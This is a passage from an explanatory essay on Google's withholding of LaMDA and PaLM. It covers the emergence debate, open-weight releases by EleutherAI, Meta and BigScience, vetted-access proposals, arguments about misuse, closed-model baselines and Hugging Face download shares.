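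LaMDA was a partial exception because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. The researchers took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly and scored them again using the probability it had given to the right option, and the jumps disappeared. They had also asked GPT-3 more questions to see whether its smaller versions did better than chance, but they couldn't do this with LaMDA. For PaLM they had only the published scores, which don't show how close the wrong answers were, so nobody could score the answers again in a different way.

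The evidence against emergence is therefore strongest for GPT-3's arithmetic, weaker for LaMDA and only indirect for PaLM. An API offering all three sizes of PaLM would have provided much of the missing evidence. But neither the API nor the weights would have shown what happened between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, because Google had trained no model between those sizes.

The dispute over emergence continues. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford work fully dispelled the idea. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes that gradual scoring smooths out some jumps but not all. Some of the evidence it cites concerns abrupt reorganisation inside a model, which researchers can study only if they have the weights.

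### Open models from EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience

Other researchers responded by training large models and releasing the weights.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Released | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | 2021 | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Early 2022 | Anyone |
| OPT, smaller versions | Meta | 125 million to 66 billion | May 2022 | Anyone |
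| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 | Researchers who applied, for non-commercial use |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | Later in 2022 | Anyone |

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat group for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3. In a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model*, it argued that important safety research requires the weights of large models, especially research into how they work inside, and that people without much money should be able to do it. It also argued that withholding such models was futile. In its view, more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple the method was and any well-funded group could then copy it.

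This second argument was only partly right, because outsiders took a long time to copy GPT-3. By early 2022, EleutherAI's largest model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size, and Meta finished a full-size equivalent about two years after OpenAI described the original. Withholding weights delayed public access, though it couldn't prevent it indefinitely. The argument is also weaker for PaLM, which was three times the size of GPT-3 and cost much more to train.

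EleutherAI thought that developers should keep some models private. It wrote that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters if it had one, because nobody could know what such a system might do. It was confident about models of GPT-3's size because GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe.

Meta's researchers wanted to let more people study large models. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that only "a few highly resourced labs" had full access to such models, and that this held back work on bias, toxicity and reliability. They aimed to match GPT-3's size and performance.

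Meta also published the team's logbook, a record of what went wrong during training. The team used 992 GPUs and had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. Papers rarely include details like these, and they help explain why PaLM's published description was not enough for anyone to reproduce it.

Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with PaLM's published ones and found that PaLM generally outperformed other models, even those of similar size. They guessed that Google had used better and more varied training text, but they couldn't test this because they had neither the model nor the text. Their guess fits the possibility that Google withheld PaLM partly to protect its data.

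BigScience, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face, built BLOOM with contributions from some EleutherAI members. BigScience wanted to publish a very large multilingual model along with its training data. Researchers can search that data to check whether it contains the questions in a test.

None of these projects was mainly a response to Google. EleutherAI's post is about GPT-3 and mentions Google's Switch Transformer only as one of several signs that other groups could build such models. EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy told VentureBeat that he didn't want "everything locked inside industry labs", a complaint about companies in general. Meta's team cited PaLM among other large models but did not single out Google for criticism. OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 without releasing its weights seems to have provoked more of this work than anything Google did, probably because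 people could try GPT-3 and see what it could do.

### Proposals for vetted access

On 17 May 2022, two weeks after Meta released OPT, Liang, Bommasani and two other academics proposed a compromise between open and closed models in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. They argued that companies should not each decide alone who may study their models. They noted that Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models, whereas OpenAI offered an API and Microsoft gave API access to selected academics.

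They proposed a review board that would consider one research project at a time:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it thinks is most needed.
2. A researcher sends in a proposal of two or three pages, covering the purpose, the kind of access required and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review it and can negotiate changes.
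4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal.
5. The developer makes the final decision and, if it agrees, provides the access.

The board would make the process public unless there was a good reason for secrecy, so people would know if a developer had overruled its recommendation. Liang and colleagues hoped that common standards would emerge from many such decisions. They also wanted academics, companies and civil society to sit on the board, since the public would not trust one that developers dominated.

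Researchers could ask for different amounts of access. For a simple test, the developer could run the model for them. Someone studying a new method of fine-tuning would need the weights, but could work with them on the developer's own computers. This arrangement would have addressed several of Google's possible objections, because outsiders could have examined PaLM without being able to copy it and used Google's chips instead of finding their own.

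The plan's main weakness is that developers would have joined voluntarily and kept the final say. The plan offered them advice, help from outside researchers and less responsibility for setting standards alone. These benefits would appeal to a company that was worried about safety and unsure what to do, but less so to one that wanted to keep its methods from competitors or didn't want to spend staff time on outside requests.

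Google's leaders had probably heard of the proposal, because the post thanks Jeff Dean for feedback, though it doesn't say whether he supported it. Liang and Bommasani also led HELM, and their team still had no access to PaLM when HELM was published six months later.

Interest in such arrangements continued after companies began selling access to their models. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (October 2023), Bucknall and Trager examined what access outside researchers need. They attributed closed releases to commercial concerns and growing concerns about misuse, and warned that developers still had to give outsiders enough access for important safety research. By then researchers could use PaLM 2 through a commercial API, but the API didn't let them examine the model's internals.

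### Arguments for withholding models

Some researchers supported withholding weights because people could use them to cause harm, an argument that predated PaLM. In 2019, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model and objected to the common assumption that more access to AI is always good.

Liang and colleagues wanted more access but still took the risk seriously. They pointed out that a single developer could cause significant harm by releasing something unsafe, and that even a release meant for researchers could let someone deploy the model without safeguards. They thought caution was sensible even for people who considered the models of 2022 fairly safe, because later models might not be.

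HELM cites a 2022 project as an example of deliberate misuse. The project, by a developer named Kilcher, showed that someone could make a language model much more toxic, and it led to an argument among researchers about reckless deployment. But HELM also found little toxic language when models did ordinary tasks, so the danger came more from deliberate misuse than from normal use.

The concern can extend to information as well as weights. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues discuss policies for sharing findings, methods and models, and warn that AI research findings can contribute to catastrophic risk. If they are right, Google's detailed PaLM paper may also have carried some risk, since other well-funded developers could learn from it what had worked.

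Bias is a weaker reason for withholding models from researchers. A company that uses a biased model in a hiring tool could hurt people, but a researcher with the same model may find out how to reduce the bias. Zhang and colleagues took this view and published results showing that their own model, OPT-175B, did worse than GPT-3 on a test of how often a model favors a stereotype (69.5 to 67.2, where lower is better).

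Much of the disagreement is about how much a release would add to what people could already do. When Google announced PaLM in April 2022, the largest open dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had about 20 billion parameters. Releasing the full PaLM would have given the public a far stronger model, so the misuse argument had some merit.

Critics also doubted that safety was the real reason. In *LLMs, Innovation, and Capitalism*, an essay she wrote mostly in February 2023, Li blamed capitalism for closed models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues later described the choice as one between the risk of misuse and an extreme concentration of power in a few companies. These arguments are about the industry and are not evidence of what Google's leaders were thinking.

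### Closed models as scientific baselines

Researchers who propose a new method usually have to compare it with a baseline, an existing model that readers already know. For some time the usual baseline was BERT, which anyone could download. By 2023, researchers were also worried that reviewers would expect comparisons with closed models such as GPT-4.

In a post that Willison (2023) quoted in April, Anna Rogers, who studies language processing, argued that scientists cannot meaningfully study closed models. She proposed that reviewers should not require comparisons with models that aren't open and reasonably reproducible, though researchers could still make them if they wanted to.

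When Zhang and colleagues at Meta compared their OPT models with GPT-3, they could not reproduce GPT-3's published results on one reading test using OpenAI's API. OPT-175B did much better than GPT-3 on a test of recognising hate speech, but they suspected that OpenAI had added safety controls to the API that lowered GPT-3's score. They had no way to check this. They could not run PaLM themselves, so they had to copy Google's figures.

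Rogers' rule has had some influence. Michaelov and colleagues note that ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major conferences on language processing, tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. In 2026 they knew of no other research venue with a policy on closed models. They also cite surveys showing that the use of closed models in research is common and in many cases growing, so many researchers evidently prefer stronger models even if they can't fully check them.

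Some researchers think closed models can still be useful for science. One clear example is enough to show that a model can do something, and a closed model can also suggest solutions that people can check independently. Google's chain-of-thought paper partly fits the first case, since it showed that a language model could solve more problems by writing out its reasoning. Its claims about why larger models benefit more are harder for outsiders to assess without access to LaMDA and PaLM.

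### Google's share of downloads

Downloads are one way to measure how Google's place among open developers has changed. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Hugging Face, which supplied its internal records.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal. Google still ranked first over the whole period, with 6.5%, but among models created between August 2024 and August 2025 it was outside the top ten, with less than the tenth developer's 2.2%.

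These percentages depend on awkward choices about how to count downloads. Automated software keeps downloading old models that few people use, so Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and only included models less than a year old at the time. But Hugging Face did not record models' creation dates before 2022, so the age filter may be unreliable for older models. A version of BERT, which Google published in 2018, still ranks second among all models.

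The ranking probably also understates the use of Google's newer models. The top-ranked developer for the latest year, with 16.4%, repackages other organisations' models so that they run more easily. If someone downloads a repackaged version of Gemma, the download appears to count towards the group that repackaged it. Longpre and colleagues also traced such copies back to the original developers, and the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI still fell.

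Google's count of more than a billion Gemma downloads does not necessarily contradict this, since it dates from 2026, after the study ended.

The study doesn't show that Google lost its position because it withheld LaMDA and PaLM. Google had been withholding large models since 2020, but its share of downloads remained high for another two years, mostly because people were downloading small models such as BERT. The decline began in 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became popular and thousands of people started publishing their own variations of it. Even if Google had released PaLM, image generators would have taken a large share of those downloads.

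Few people would have downloaded the largest PaLM even if Google had released it. Half of the downloads in 2023 were of models with 326 million parameters or fewer. The smallest PaLM might have been popular, but download data can't measure demand for a model that was never available.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026. Google had been releasing Gemma models for two years by then, so its earlier decisions about PaLM can explain only a small part of that gap, if any.
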